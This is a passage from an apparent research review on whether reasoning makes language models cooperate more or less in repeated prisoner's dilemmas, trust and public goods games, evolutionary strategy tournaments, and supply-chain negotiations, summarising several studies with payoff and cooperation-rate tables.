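In round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model first spent about ten sentences restating the prompt. It then went through the history several times, and its belief that the opponent always cooperates rose and fell before settling around sentence 34. Within about five more sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply, and it then stayed high.

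Across all 50 games against this opponent, the model's average belief that the opponent always cooperates rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In the game the paper shows in full, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

| 30 rounds with an unconditional cooperator | Model | Partner | Joint payoff |
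|---|---|---|---|
| The model cooperates throughout | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| The model defects from round 8 | 136 | 21 | 157 |

The model thus gained 46 points by recognising the partner, and the partner lost 69. The next table shows how often the model identified each of the other opponents' strategies and how likely it was to choose the best move for its own payoff. "Before" means the model had to answer with the same history without reasoning.

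| Opponent | Best move | Identified before → after | Chance of best move before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | Defect | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

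Reasoning helped the model choose its best move against every opponent except tit-for-tat, the only reciprocator that would have resumed cooperating if the model defected and then cooperated again. The model would have cooperated with tit-for-tat 71% of the time without reasoning, but did so 35% of the time after reasoning. Much of the improvement against other opponents required little understanding of them. For example, defecting is the best reply to a random player, and the model usually defected against one without recognizing that it was random.

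The theory predicts that a player who recognises tit-for-tat should cooperate, and the study gives some support for this. The model tended to cooperate in rounds where it ended with the correct belief about its partner's strategy. But further reasoning often led it to abandon that belief. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended with the wrong strategy, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one of these rounds, it had settled on tit-for-tat by about sentence 50. At sentence 67 it returned to one of its own past defections, and within a few more sentences it had abandoned the correct belief and was moving towards defection.

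The model's own defections also produced some of the evidence that misled it. Tit-for-tat defects after the model defects. If the model then defects again, the visible history fills with mutual defection, and tit-for-tat looks like an opponent that always defects. Over the games, the average belief that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

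After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history looks the same whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or always defects, so the model would have to cooperate to find out. Suppose it cooperates twice in a row and goes back to defecting if the partner hasn't cooperated by then. With a 70% chance of another round, this gains about 3.7 points on average against tit-for-tat, compared with continuing to defect, and loses 1.7 against a partner that always defects. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat is at least about one in three.

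Even so, some mistakes in this game lose far more points than others. The 70% chance of another round is barely above the 2/3 at which cooperating with tit-for-tat becomes the best policy. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player can expect 10 points if it keeps cooperating, 9.8 if it alternates between defecting and cooperating, and 7.3 if it always defects. A model that occasionally exploits tit-for-tat therefore loses almost nothing, while getting stuck in mutual defection hurts both players.

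The timing suggests that beliefs influence decisions. For all five opponents, changes in the model's belief predicted later changes in its chosen action better than the reverse. The model typically settled on an action only when its reasoning was 98% complete. However, the comparison with answers given before reasoning covers only single decisions. The game histories came from a model that reasoned in every round, so the study doesn't show how whole games would have gone without reasoning. A larger model might also handle tit-for-tat better.

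### Looking back or looking ahead

Other models also misread long histories. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four repeated social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. The prompts stated a 99% chance of another round, told the models to aim for long-term reward and required step-by-step reasoning. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew, even though these conditions should make cooperation easy to justify.

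In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. In the trust game, the cooperation rate of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Each model played copies of itself, so defecting did not give it a lasting advantage over a more generous partner.

The ten other combinations stayed at or above 95% cooperation regardless of how much history the models could see. To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared how often the reasoning used words about long-term benefits with how often it used words about past moves and risk. With 80 rounds visible, the share of words about long-term benefits was 0.504 where cooperation lasted and 0.340 where it declined.

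They then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in the four games, three of which were not in the training data. This experiment is better evidence than the word counts because it changes the reasoning and then measures the behavior. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Removing step-by-step reasoning also often reduced the decline.

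In these results, whether reasoning helps in long games depends on what the model reasons about. A model that searches a long record for signs of danger will usually find some, and it may then stop comparing future payoffs.

### Reaching equilibrium without cooperating

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows mathematically where models end up if they learn about each other correctly and respond sensibly. "Zero-shot" here means that the agents need no extra training for the game. Each agent starts with a range of strategies that its partner might be playing and adjusts the probability of each one after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities, works out the best long-term plan against it, and follows that plan.

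Acting on a single guess costs something while the agent is unsure. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives strategy k a probability p_k, its plan is worse than the best reply to its beliefs by at most

1 − Σ p_k².

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two strategies, the bound is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02. As the agent becomes more certain, its plan approaches a best reply.

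The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't rule out anything that can happen and that the partner's true strategy is on its list. Over time, the moves must reveal either that strategy or others that call for the same response. The agents must also carry out the plans they choose. The theorem excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

The requirement that the list include the partner's true strategy is especially hard to meet when the partner is also learning. Its strategy is then the whole rule it uses to form beliefs and choose moves based on them, and a short list of familiar strategies is unlikely to include that rule.

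If the assumptions hold, there is almost certainly a round after which the agents' play stays as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds this takes or which equilibrium the agents will reach. Two agents that always defect because each expects the other to always defect satisfy its conclusion. Their beliefs are correct and neither can gain by changing its play alone, but they miss the gains from cooperation.

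Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the partner's next move, as GPT-4 does with social chain-of-thought. These agents eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Self-interest can give an agent a reason to cooperate only if the agent predicts how its partner will respond in later rounds.

To test these predictions, Kang had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games for at least 200 rounds, 20 times per condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and its partner lost 5. One version of the agent chose directly, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. Another predicted the next move before choosing. The full version inferred which strategy from a list its partner was using and planned ahead. The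 table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over rounds 190 to 200.

| Method | Play matches some equilibrium | Play follows the cooperative path named in the prompt | The same, with payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict the next move | 100% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Infer the strategy and plan ahead | 100% | 99.5% | 72.7% |

The first column of results counts mutual defection as a success, so the joint payoff behind a perfect score could be 0 or 6 points a round. For the other two columns, Kang described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agent that its partner might well follow it. The strategy was to cooperate, defect for three rounds after being exploited, and then forgive. Agents using all three methods received this description, but only those that planned ahead used it to sustain cooperation. Planning still had a large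 advantage when the prompt omitted the payoffs and the agents had to learn them from noisy rewards.

The cooperative result therefore depends on the prompt giving the agent a favorable expectation of its partner. An agent that expects its partner to retaliate against defection and to forgive does better by cooperating, but the same planning would lead it to defect if it expected the partner to defect regardless. The result also only partly reflects the model's own reasoning, because the model chose the partner's likely strategy from the list, while a program simulated the possible replies and picked the one with the highest value.

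## Do reasoning models ever cooperate more than non-reasoning ones in social dilemmas?

Reasoning models sometimes cooperate more than non-reasoning ones, even without the kind of prompt and planning program that helped Kang's agents cooperate. However, the clear increases come from comparisons between two models that differ in more than reasoning. When researchers ran the same model with and without reasoning, cooperation with reasoning was usually about the same or lower.

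### Three pairs of models in ten games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tests 25 models, including three pairs made up of a standard and a thinking version of the same model. These six models played ten games that the study classes as cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Each model played against 16 models, including a copy of itself, and against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, so both members of a pair faced the same set of partners.

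The table gives percentages, with the standard version to the left of each arrow and the thinking version to the right. The last column, calculated from the study's counts of rounds, shows how often the partner had cooperated in the previous round.

| Pair | Cooperates overall | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
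| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 | 46 → 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → with thinking | 28.5 → 26.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 | 39 → 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → with thinking | 39.8 → 39.3 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 | 50 → 50 |

DeepSeek R1 cooperated 5.6 percentage points more than V3. Given the spread of the results, the margin of error is just under 5 points, so the difference is probably not chance. But V3 and R1 are different models, and their training may explain the difference just as well as R1's reasoning does. The result contrasts with Li and Shirado's single-round games, in which R1 never cooperated and V3 sometimes did.

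R1's extra cooperation came after defections. It was slightly less likely than V3 to cooperate after its partner had cooperated, but more than twice as likely to cooperate after its partner had defected. Cooperating after a defection makes a player easier to exploit, but it can also end a run of mutual defection. R1's partners had cooperated in 53% of the previous rounds, compared with 46% for V3's, so its forgiveness may have led some of them to cooperate.

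The Gemini and Claude pairs are better tests of reasoning, because each pair appears to be one model with thinking switched on and off. Their differences of 2.0 and 0.5 points are within the margin of error. In these games, thinking caused no collapse comparable to the one Li and Shirado saw with Qwen3-30B, but it did make both models a little less forgiving.

Thinking also raised the strategic depth score in all three pairs. One game used for this score is the beauty contest, in which players name a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should say 33. A player who expects everyone to work that out should say 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude were therefore better at anticipating others, but they cooperated about as much as the non-thinking versions. Based on Li and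 Shirado's findings, one might have expected cooperation to fall as strategic depth rose.

The standard versions could also write text before choosing, which weakens the comparison. The study collected this text from all the models and analysed it as their reasoning. For Gemini and Claude, the comparison may therefore have measured the effect of additional thinking on models that already reasoned a little.

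A higher cooperation rate does not always mean a higher joint payoff in this study. In its standard prisoner's dilemma, the two players together earn 2 points if both defect, 5 if only one defects and 6 if both cooperate. In the harshest version, a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 0, so the pair earns more than the 6 it would get from mutual cooperation.

The study's labels also make it hard to judge its conclusion that which company made a model matters more to cooperation than whether the model can reason. It labels only R1 and the thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as thinking models. It labels GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro as standard, although Hayler and colleagues varied GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort and *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* classes Gemini 3 as a reasoning model. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and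 Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%. If both reasoned, reasoning models were among both the least and the most cooperative in the study.

### Two generations against generous and extortionate partners

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects* compares an older generation of models with a newer one in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 3 each, while a lone defector got 7 and its partner 2. The pair's total was therefore 6 if neither cooperated, 9 if one did and 10 if both did, so each additional cooperator raised the joint payoff.

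The first study tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in 702 games each. The second tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in 180 games each. Every model played against two kinds of scripted partner. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and tolerated some defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating, but never let that player come out ahead. The researchers also told the models whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and after each round showed them a picture of the partner's facial expression.

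| Partner | Older models, % cooperating | Newer reasoning models, % cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 74.4 | 91.2 |
| Extortionate | 33.4 (probably a misprint) | 17.7 |
| Cooperative reputation | 58.5 | 61.9 |
| Competitive reputation | 33.4 | 41.5 |

The older models' cooperation rate with extortionate partners is identical to their rate with partners of competitive reputation, and it doesn't fit the other figures. It implies an average cooperation rate of 53.9% across the two strategies. But the older models' highest rate for any reputation was 58.5%, with partners of cooperative reputation, so their average across the three reputations can't be above about 50%. The correct rate with extortionate partners is therefore probably 26% or less. The older models' averages may also include human players, because the statistical analysis pooled the models with participants from an earlier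 experiment.

Despite these doubts, the newer models clearly cooperated more with generous partners and probably cooperated less with extortionate ones. They relied more on the partner's actions and less on its expressions. The older models cooperated more when the partner's expressions were cooperative, but the newer models as a group showed no such effect overall.

The change in average cooperation rate also varied by company. Claude's rate barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.7%, while OpenAI's rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2. Google's rate was 52.3% for Gemini 3, but it may have risen or fallen, because Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was somewhere between those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

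GPT-5.2's higher cooperation rate did not hold in the last round, when a partner can no longer respond. In that round it always defected against generous partners, as a self-interested player would. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but if the reputation was bad, its choice depended partly on the partner's expressions. In the 25-model study, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped from 54.1% in round 9 to zero in round 10.

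Claude 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round. If the partner also cooperates, Claude scores 2 points less than if it had defected, and the partner scores 3 more. Because Claude could expect nothing in return, this comes close to being evidence against the self-interest claim. It is weaker evidence if Claude overlooked that the game was ending or treated the cover story as a real working relationship.

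These changes can't be attributed to reasoning alone because, as the researchers warn, the two generations of models also differ in training data, human feedback, size and safety tuning. They partly tested this in the harmony game by reducing how much the newer models could think. The newer models still cooperated more than the older ones, which cooperated in only about 60% of cases, so some of the improvement may come from training rather than from thinking during the game. As a next step, the researchers propose switching reasoning on and off in one fixed model.

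The prompts also differed. The researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision, but in the main runs the older models gave only their choices. The researchers kept the older models' games with explanations in a separate set because asking for explanations can change behavior. The newer models may therefore have cooperated differently partly because of the prompt.

### The same model with and without written reasoning

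Liu and colleagues come closer to the experiment that those researchers propose. They ran their repeated dilemmas between copies of seven open models under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only a decision. The weights were the same in both conditions, so differences must come from the reasoning or from other effects of the changed prompt.

Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's. When the models could not see any past rounds, reasoning lowered cooperation in all seven, from an average of 97% to 43%. Gemma 3 12B fell from 99.9% to 2.7%. When they could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time, with or without reasoning. Gemma's rate was 100.0%, so it must have cooperated even in the first round, before its partner had done anything. Knowing that each player could respond to the other seems to have been enough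 for the models to cooperate when they reasoned.

Longer histories had the opposite effect in many of the other games. The next table shows some of the largest changes when 80 past rounds were visible. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gains 2 points and the higher loses 2. Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation. In their trust game, two cooperators get 10 points each and two defectors get 4 each. In their public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool that grows by half.

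| Model and game | Cooperation without → with reasoning | Average payoff per player without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust | 100% → 6.9% | 10.00 → 4.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's | 85.2% → 8.0% | 4.85 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B, traveler's | 100% → 35.3% | 5.00 → 3.34 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 100% → 50.3% | 1.50 → 1.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods | 0% → 53.0% | 1.00 → 1.26 |
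| Gemma 3 12B, trust | 0.1% → 9.5% | 4.01 → 5.19 |

Because the players are copies of each other, the joint payoff rises and falls with the average payoff. Reasoning cut the Llama pair's joint payoff by more than half. For Qwen, cooperation fell almost as sharply but the payoff fell by only 18%, which suggests that both copies were mostly claiming 4 points instead of 5. The drop in cooperation therefore overstates the loss in joint payoff in the traveler's dilemma.

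Gemma's results show why reasoning can either raise or lower the joint payoff. Without reasoning, Gemma almost always cooperated in two of the games and almost never in the other two, which looks more like a fixed default than a response to the payoffs. Reasoning moved it away from that default, so it cooperated less in the first two games, which lowered the joint payoff, and more in the other two, which raised it.

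Removing reasoning prevented some of the decline in cooperation that occurs when models see a longer history of past rounds. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation with reasoning fell from 50.8% with two visible rounds to 6.9% with 80. Without reasoning, it was 100% at both lengths. But Llama-4-Scout's cooperation declined either way, from 45.0% to 2.2% with reasoning and from 42.7% to 10.2% without. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning worsens the decline because models use it to list past defections, which then seem to justify retaliation.

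Two of the seven models, both versions of GPT-OSS, are reasoning models. They may have reasoned first even when asked for only a decision, so the other five give a cleaner comparison.

### How the comparisons divide

The next table shows the number of results in each direction across all three papers. A difference counts as a change only if it is at least five percentage points. The figures from Liu and colleagues are counts of model and game combinations, and "long history" means 80 past rounds were visible.

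| Comparison | Same weights? | More cooperation with reasoning | About the same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten games | Apparently | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, ten games | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.2; Claude 3.5 and 4.6 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seven open models, prisoner's dilemma, no history | Yes | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Five open models, four games, long history | Yes | 3 | 9 | 8 |
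| Two GPT-OSS models, four games, long history | Yes, but both may reason anyway | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If even the smallest differences count, the two long-history rows together contain 17 decreases in cooperation, 4 increases and 7 ties. The rows shouldn't be combined into a single score, because one model appears in several games and Liu and colleagues contribute far more comparisons than the other two papers. The two 2025 studies that began the debate and the prisoner's dilemma results of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos would add more decreases.

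Grouping the results by study design is more informative than counting them. Both increases outside Liu and colleagues' study come from pairs of different models, so they show that a reasoning model can cooperate more than a non-reasoning one, but not that reasoning caused the increase. Gemma's gains come from the same weights under two prompts, which makes them better evidence that reasoning itself can raise cooperation and the joint payoff. Still, among models run both with and without reasoning, decreases are more common.

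The tests also differ in who the models played and for how long. The Gemini and Claude pairs played a wide range of partners for about ten rounds, while Liu and colleagues' models played only copies of themselves, for up to 500 rounds. If two copies stop cooperating, each can reinforce the other's behavior for hundreds of rounds, so a small effect of reasoning on each decision can become a large difference in the average.

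### Changing what a model reasons about

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking public goods reasoning, which allows a test of whether the amount of reasoning is what matters for cooperation. If it were, a model that writes out its reasoning would keep cooperating less whatever it wrote. The training added an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The next table compares the cooperation rates of the original and trained models with 80 past rounds visible.

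| Game | Original, no reasoning | Original, step by step | With adapter, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods | 100% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 18.1% | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust | 44.9% | 34.8% | 100% |

Reasoning lowered the original model's cooperation in all four games, though only slightly in the traveler's dilemma. With the adapter, the model still reasoned step by step, but it cooperated at least as much as the original did without reasoning, or at most a tenth of a point less. It gained most in the two games where answering directly had worked badly. For this model, the content of the reasoning mattered more than whether it reasoned.

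The adapter may simply have taught Mistral to cooperate, although Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their style, not for the moves they ended in. The cooperative move was called A0 in the training game and, according to the paper's description of the rules, also in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. A model that had only learned to answer A0 would also have scored 100% in those two games.

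The traveler's dilemma is a better test because A0 is the lowest claim and cooperation means choosing A3. The adapted model usually chose A3, so it had learned more than to favor one label. But its play was less stable than the averages suggest. With 5, 20 or 40 past rounds visible, the players undercut each other toward the lowest claim in between 12% and 25% of the runs. The model may also have learned only a general preference for the cooperative option. Training another adapter on equally cooperative answers with a different style of reasoning would help show whether the reasoning itself matters.

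In another experiment, Liu and colleagues left the models unchanged but replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. The history was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and it fell again as they put back more of the real rounds. The length of the history was therefore not the main problem, and the same models could reason their way to cooperation when the history justified it.

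However, the models trusted their partner based on invented records. That did no lasting harm here because the partner was a copy given an equally favorable history. The adapter results also come from models paired with copies of themselves, so they don't show whether the adapted Mistral would keep cooperating with a partner that always defects.

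## Does reasoning protect a model from exploitation, and does the group gain from it?

A model that keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects is being exploited, and it does better if it notices and stops, though the pair's combined score may not rise. The table shows the total scores over ten rounds of Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (8 points each if both cooperate, 5 each if both defect, and 10 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

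| First player | Partner | First player | Partner | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects twice, then cooperates | 71 | 71 | 142 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and defects in the other nine. Defecting in those nine rounds instead of cooperating takes 45 points from the partner but adds nothing to the total, because the pair earns 10 points in any round with at least one defection. The joint payoff rises only if retaliation, or the prospect of it, leads the partner to cooperate.

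### What retaliation costs the pair

Suppose a lone defector gets T, its victim gets S, and two defectors get P each. If the victim starts defecting too, the pair's total changes by 2P − (T + S) per round. That change is 10 − 10 = 0 in the example. With the payoffs from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 for a lone defector and its victim), it is 2 − 5 = −3. Over ten rounds against a permanent defector, switching from constant cooperation to tit-for-tat raises a player's score from 0 to 9 but lowers the pair's total from 50 to 23.

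With these payoffs, retaliation can still raise the pair's combined score if it works quickly. If the partner defects for d rounds and then cooperates for the rest, a tit-for-tat player and the partner together earn 62 − 4d points. This exceeds the 50 points they would earn from unresisted exploitation only if the partner stops defecting after one or two rounds.

An experiment by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube with the same payoffs shows that reasoning can protect a model in this way. After reasoning, their model defected far more often against a partner that always defected. This raised the model's expected score per round from 0.34 to 0.94 but lowered the joint payoff from about 4.0 to 2.2, because the partner would not cooperate in response.

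### Which strategies survive selection

A model can also plan its defence before a game starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, again with the 3, 1, 5 and 0 payoffs. They told the models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and collected 25 strategies for each attitude under each of three prompts. GPT-4o turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Some matches included noise, a 10% chance that a player's move would flip.

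The cooperative and neutral strategies usually opened by cooperating and then broadly followed tit-for-tat, so they retaliated against defection. With the basic prompt and no noise, two cooperative GPT-4o strategies earned 3.00 points each per round. When a cooperative strategy played an aggressive one, the cooperative strategy earned 1.55 and the aggressive one 2.09. The reported cooperation rates imply that both players defected in about half of those rounds. The aggressive strategy won the match, but earned less than a cooperative strategy would have in its place.

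Willis and colleagues tested which attitudes would last under competition by forming populations of 12 agents. Each agent had one attitude and drew a new strategy of that type for every match. After each tournament, the researchers copied one agent, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and replaced a randomly picked agent with the copy. They repeated this until only one attitude was left.

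Selection mostly favored the cooperative and neutral attitudes over the aggressive one. If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would have taken over in a third of runs that began with four agents of each attitude. They took over in 4% to 19% of those runs without noise and 15% to 37% with noise. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, the rate expected by chance was two thirds, and they took over in 35% to 66% of runs without noise and 41% to 63% with noise.

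Selection would still favor a defector over undefended cooperators. If one permanent defector plays against 11 agents that always cooperate, it earns 5 points from each of them every round, for a total of 55. Each cooperator earns 3 from each of the ten other cooperators and nothing from the defector, for a total of 30. If the 11 others play tit-for-tat instead, the defector averages about 11 points per round over a long match, and each of them averages about 31. Retaliation benefits the group in that population because it stops exploitation from spreading, even though it lowers the joint payoff of each match with the defector.

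This defence loses more points when there is noise, meaning that moves can flip by accident. With noise, two cooperative Claude strategies written with the basic prompt earned 2.07 points each per round, down from 2.99 without it, probably because they retaliated against accidents as if they were attempts at exploitation. GPT-4o's equivalent strategies earned 2.62 with noise. Willis and colleagues also suggest that noise makes a mildly aggressive strategy's defections look like mistakes.

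### Self-critique helps aggressive strategies too

One of the prompts, self-critique, required extra reasoning by having the model list weaknesses in its strategy and then rewrite it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran each selection process 500 times instead of 100. The table combines results from both studies. Each arrow goes from the result with the basic prompt to the result with self-critique, both without noise. The last column is for populations that started with equal numbers of each attitude.

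| Model | Joint payoff per round, aggressive meets cooperative | Joint payoff per round, two cooperative | Runs in which aggression takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.64 → 5.10 | 6.00 → 5.98 | 14% → 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.83 → 4.28 | 5.98 → 5.72 | 4% → 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 → 5.59 | 5.96 → 5.99 | 2% → 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.48 → 3.76 | 6.00 → 6.00 | 2% → 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.80 → 4.66 | 6.00 → 5.37 | 14% → 27% |
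| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.15 → 2.77 | 6.00 → 5.69 | 2% → 4% |

Self-critique raised the joint payoff when an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one in five of the six models. Willis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's revised aggressive strategies did better because they cooperated more, which also helped their opponents. But with self-critique, aggressive strategies also took over more often in every model, although the increases for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini could be due to chance. Willis and colleagues consider this dangerous because aggressive strategies that earn nearly as much as cooperative ones are more likely to persist.

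The danger depends partly on how the revised strategies behave once they have taken over. Two aggressive Claude Sonnet 4.6 strategies earned a combined 2.00 points per round before revision and 4.86 after it. A takeover was therefore much less harmful after revision, although it was also more likely. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more worrying. Its aggressive and cooperative strategies earned almost the same against each other before revision, but afterwards the aggressive ones earned 2.29 and the cooperative ones 1.47.

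The comparison with self-critique varies reasoning within one model, but it doesn't show whether reasoning makes cooperative strategies resist exploitation, because every model wrote out a strategy even with the basic prompt. The newer models also did no better when conditions worked against cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar found that with an aggressive majority and noise, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

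Retaliating against a particular defector is also much harder in a large group. A follow-up by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small recent models write strategies for games with many players, under instructions to put either themselves or the group first. In a public goods game with 64 players, where contributions are again doubled, an agent that stops giving its one point lowers every other member's payoff by only about 0.03 points, whether or not that member contributes. The agents see only how many others contributed, so they can't single out a defector. When simulated users copied the choices of higher earners, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and joint payoffs were low. The models wrote their strategies at low reasoning effort, so it is unclear whether more effort would have produced a better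 defence.

### Accepting a deal that is worse than none

In a negotiation, an agent can protect itself by refusing a bad deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. The supplier makes goods for 30 each and the retailer resells them for 60. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Liang and Xu prompted each agent to reject any contract that would lose it money.

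The main experiment paired each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a copy of itself. The available surplus in the table is the largest joint profit the two sides could make. Each extra round reduced the agents' payoffs by 10% to 60%, depending on the condition.

| Model tier | Agreements that lose money for at least one side | Available surplus realised | The same, after the cost of delay |
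|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.0% | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle | 0.6% | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 19.2% | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All | 6.5% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The tiers measure general capability, not reasoning, but the bad contracts were concentrated in the two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini at 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one reasoning model in the baseline tier, had a rate of 2.9%. Liang and Xu caution that the two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements. Size also appears to matter. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 5.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and zero for the largest.

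Reasoning plausibly helps agents avoid accepting a loss, because spotting one takes calculation. A seller only has to check that the payment covers 30 per unit, while a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand. Buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of agreements and sellers in 1.4%. In 79% of these cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. But a simple program could make the same check, and Liang and Xu recommend one for weaker models.

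For a given order size, a bad payment term hurts the side that accepts it but doesn't change the pair's joint profit. Suppose a high-demand buyer orders 80 units. Its expected revenue is about 4,560 and the goods cost 2,400 to make, so the joint profit is about 2,160 whatever the payment.

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts a payment of 4,800 | −240 | 2,400 | 2,160 |
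| Buyer refuses and talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They agree on 3,480 instead | 1,080 | 1,080 | 2,160 |

If the buyer refuses and no better offer follows, the buyer avoids a loss of 240 but the pair forgoes a joint profit of 2,160. A new price alone only divides the same profit differently, so the joint payoff rises only if the parties also improve the quantity. This fits Liang and Xu's breakdown of the 4.6% of surplus that the agents failed to realise. Loss-making agreements accounted for only 0.6 percentage points, failed negotiations for 1.1, and poor terms in otherwise acceptable contracts for 2.9.

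Liang and Xu varied reasoning effort directly in one model, GPT-5.2. Going from low to high effort shortened negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 and raised the surplus left after the cost of delay from 70.7% to 78.5%. The two sides' combined gain therefore rose when delay was costly. Without that cost, neither the surplus realised nor its division between the parties changed significantly. The test provides little evidence on whether reasoning protects a model from exploitation, because GPT-5.2 already avoided loss-making contracts at medium effort.

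### Budgets and overpayment

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied similar failures in consumer sales. Nine models bargained as buyers and sellers over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

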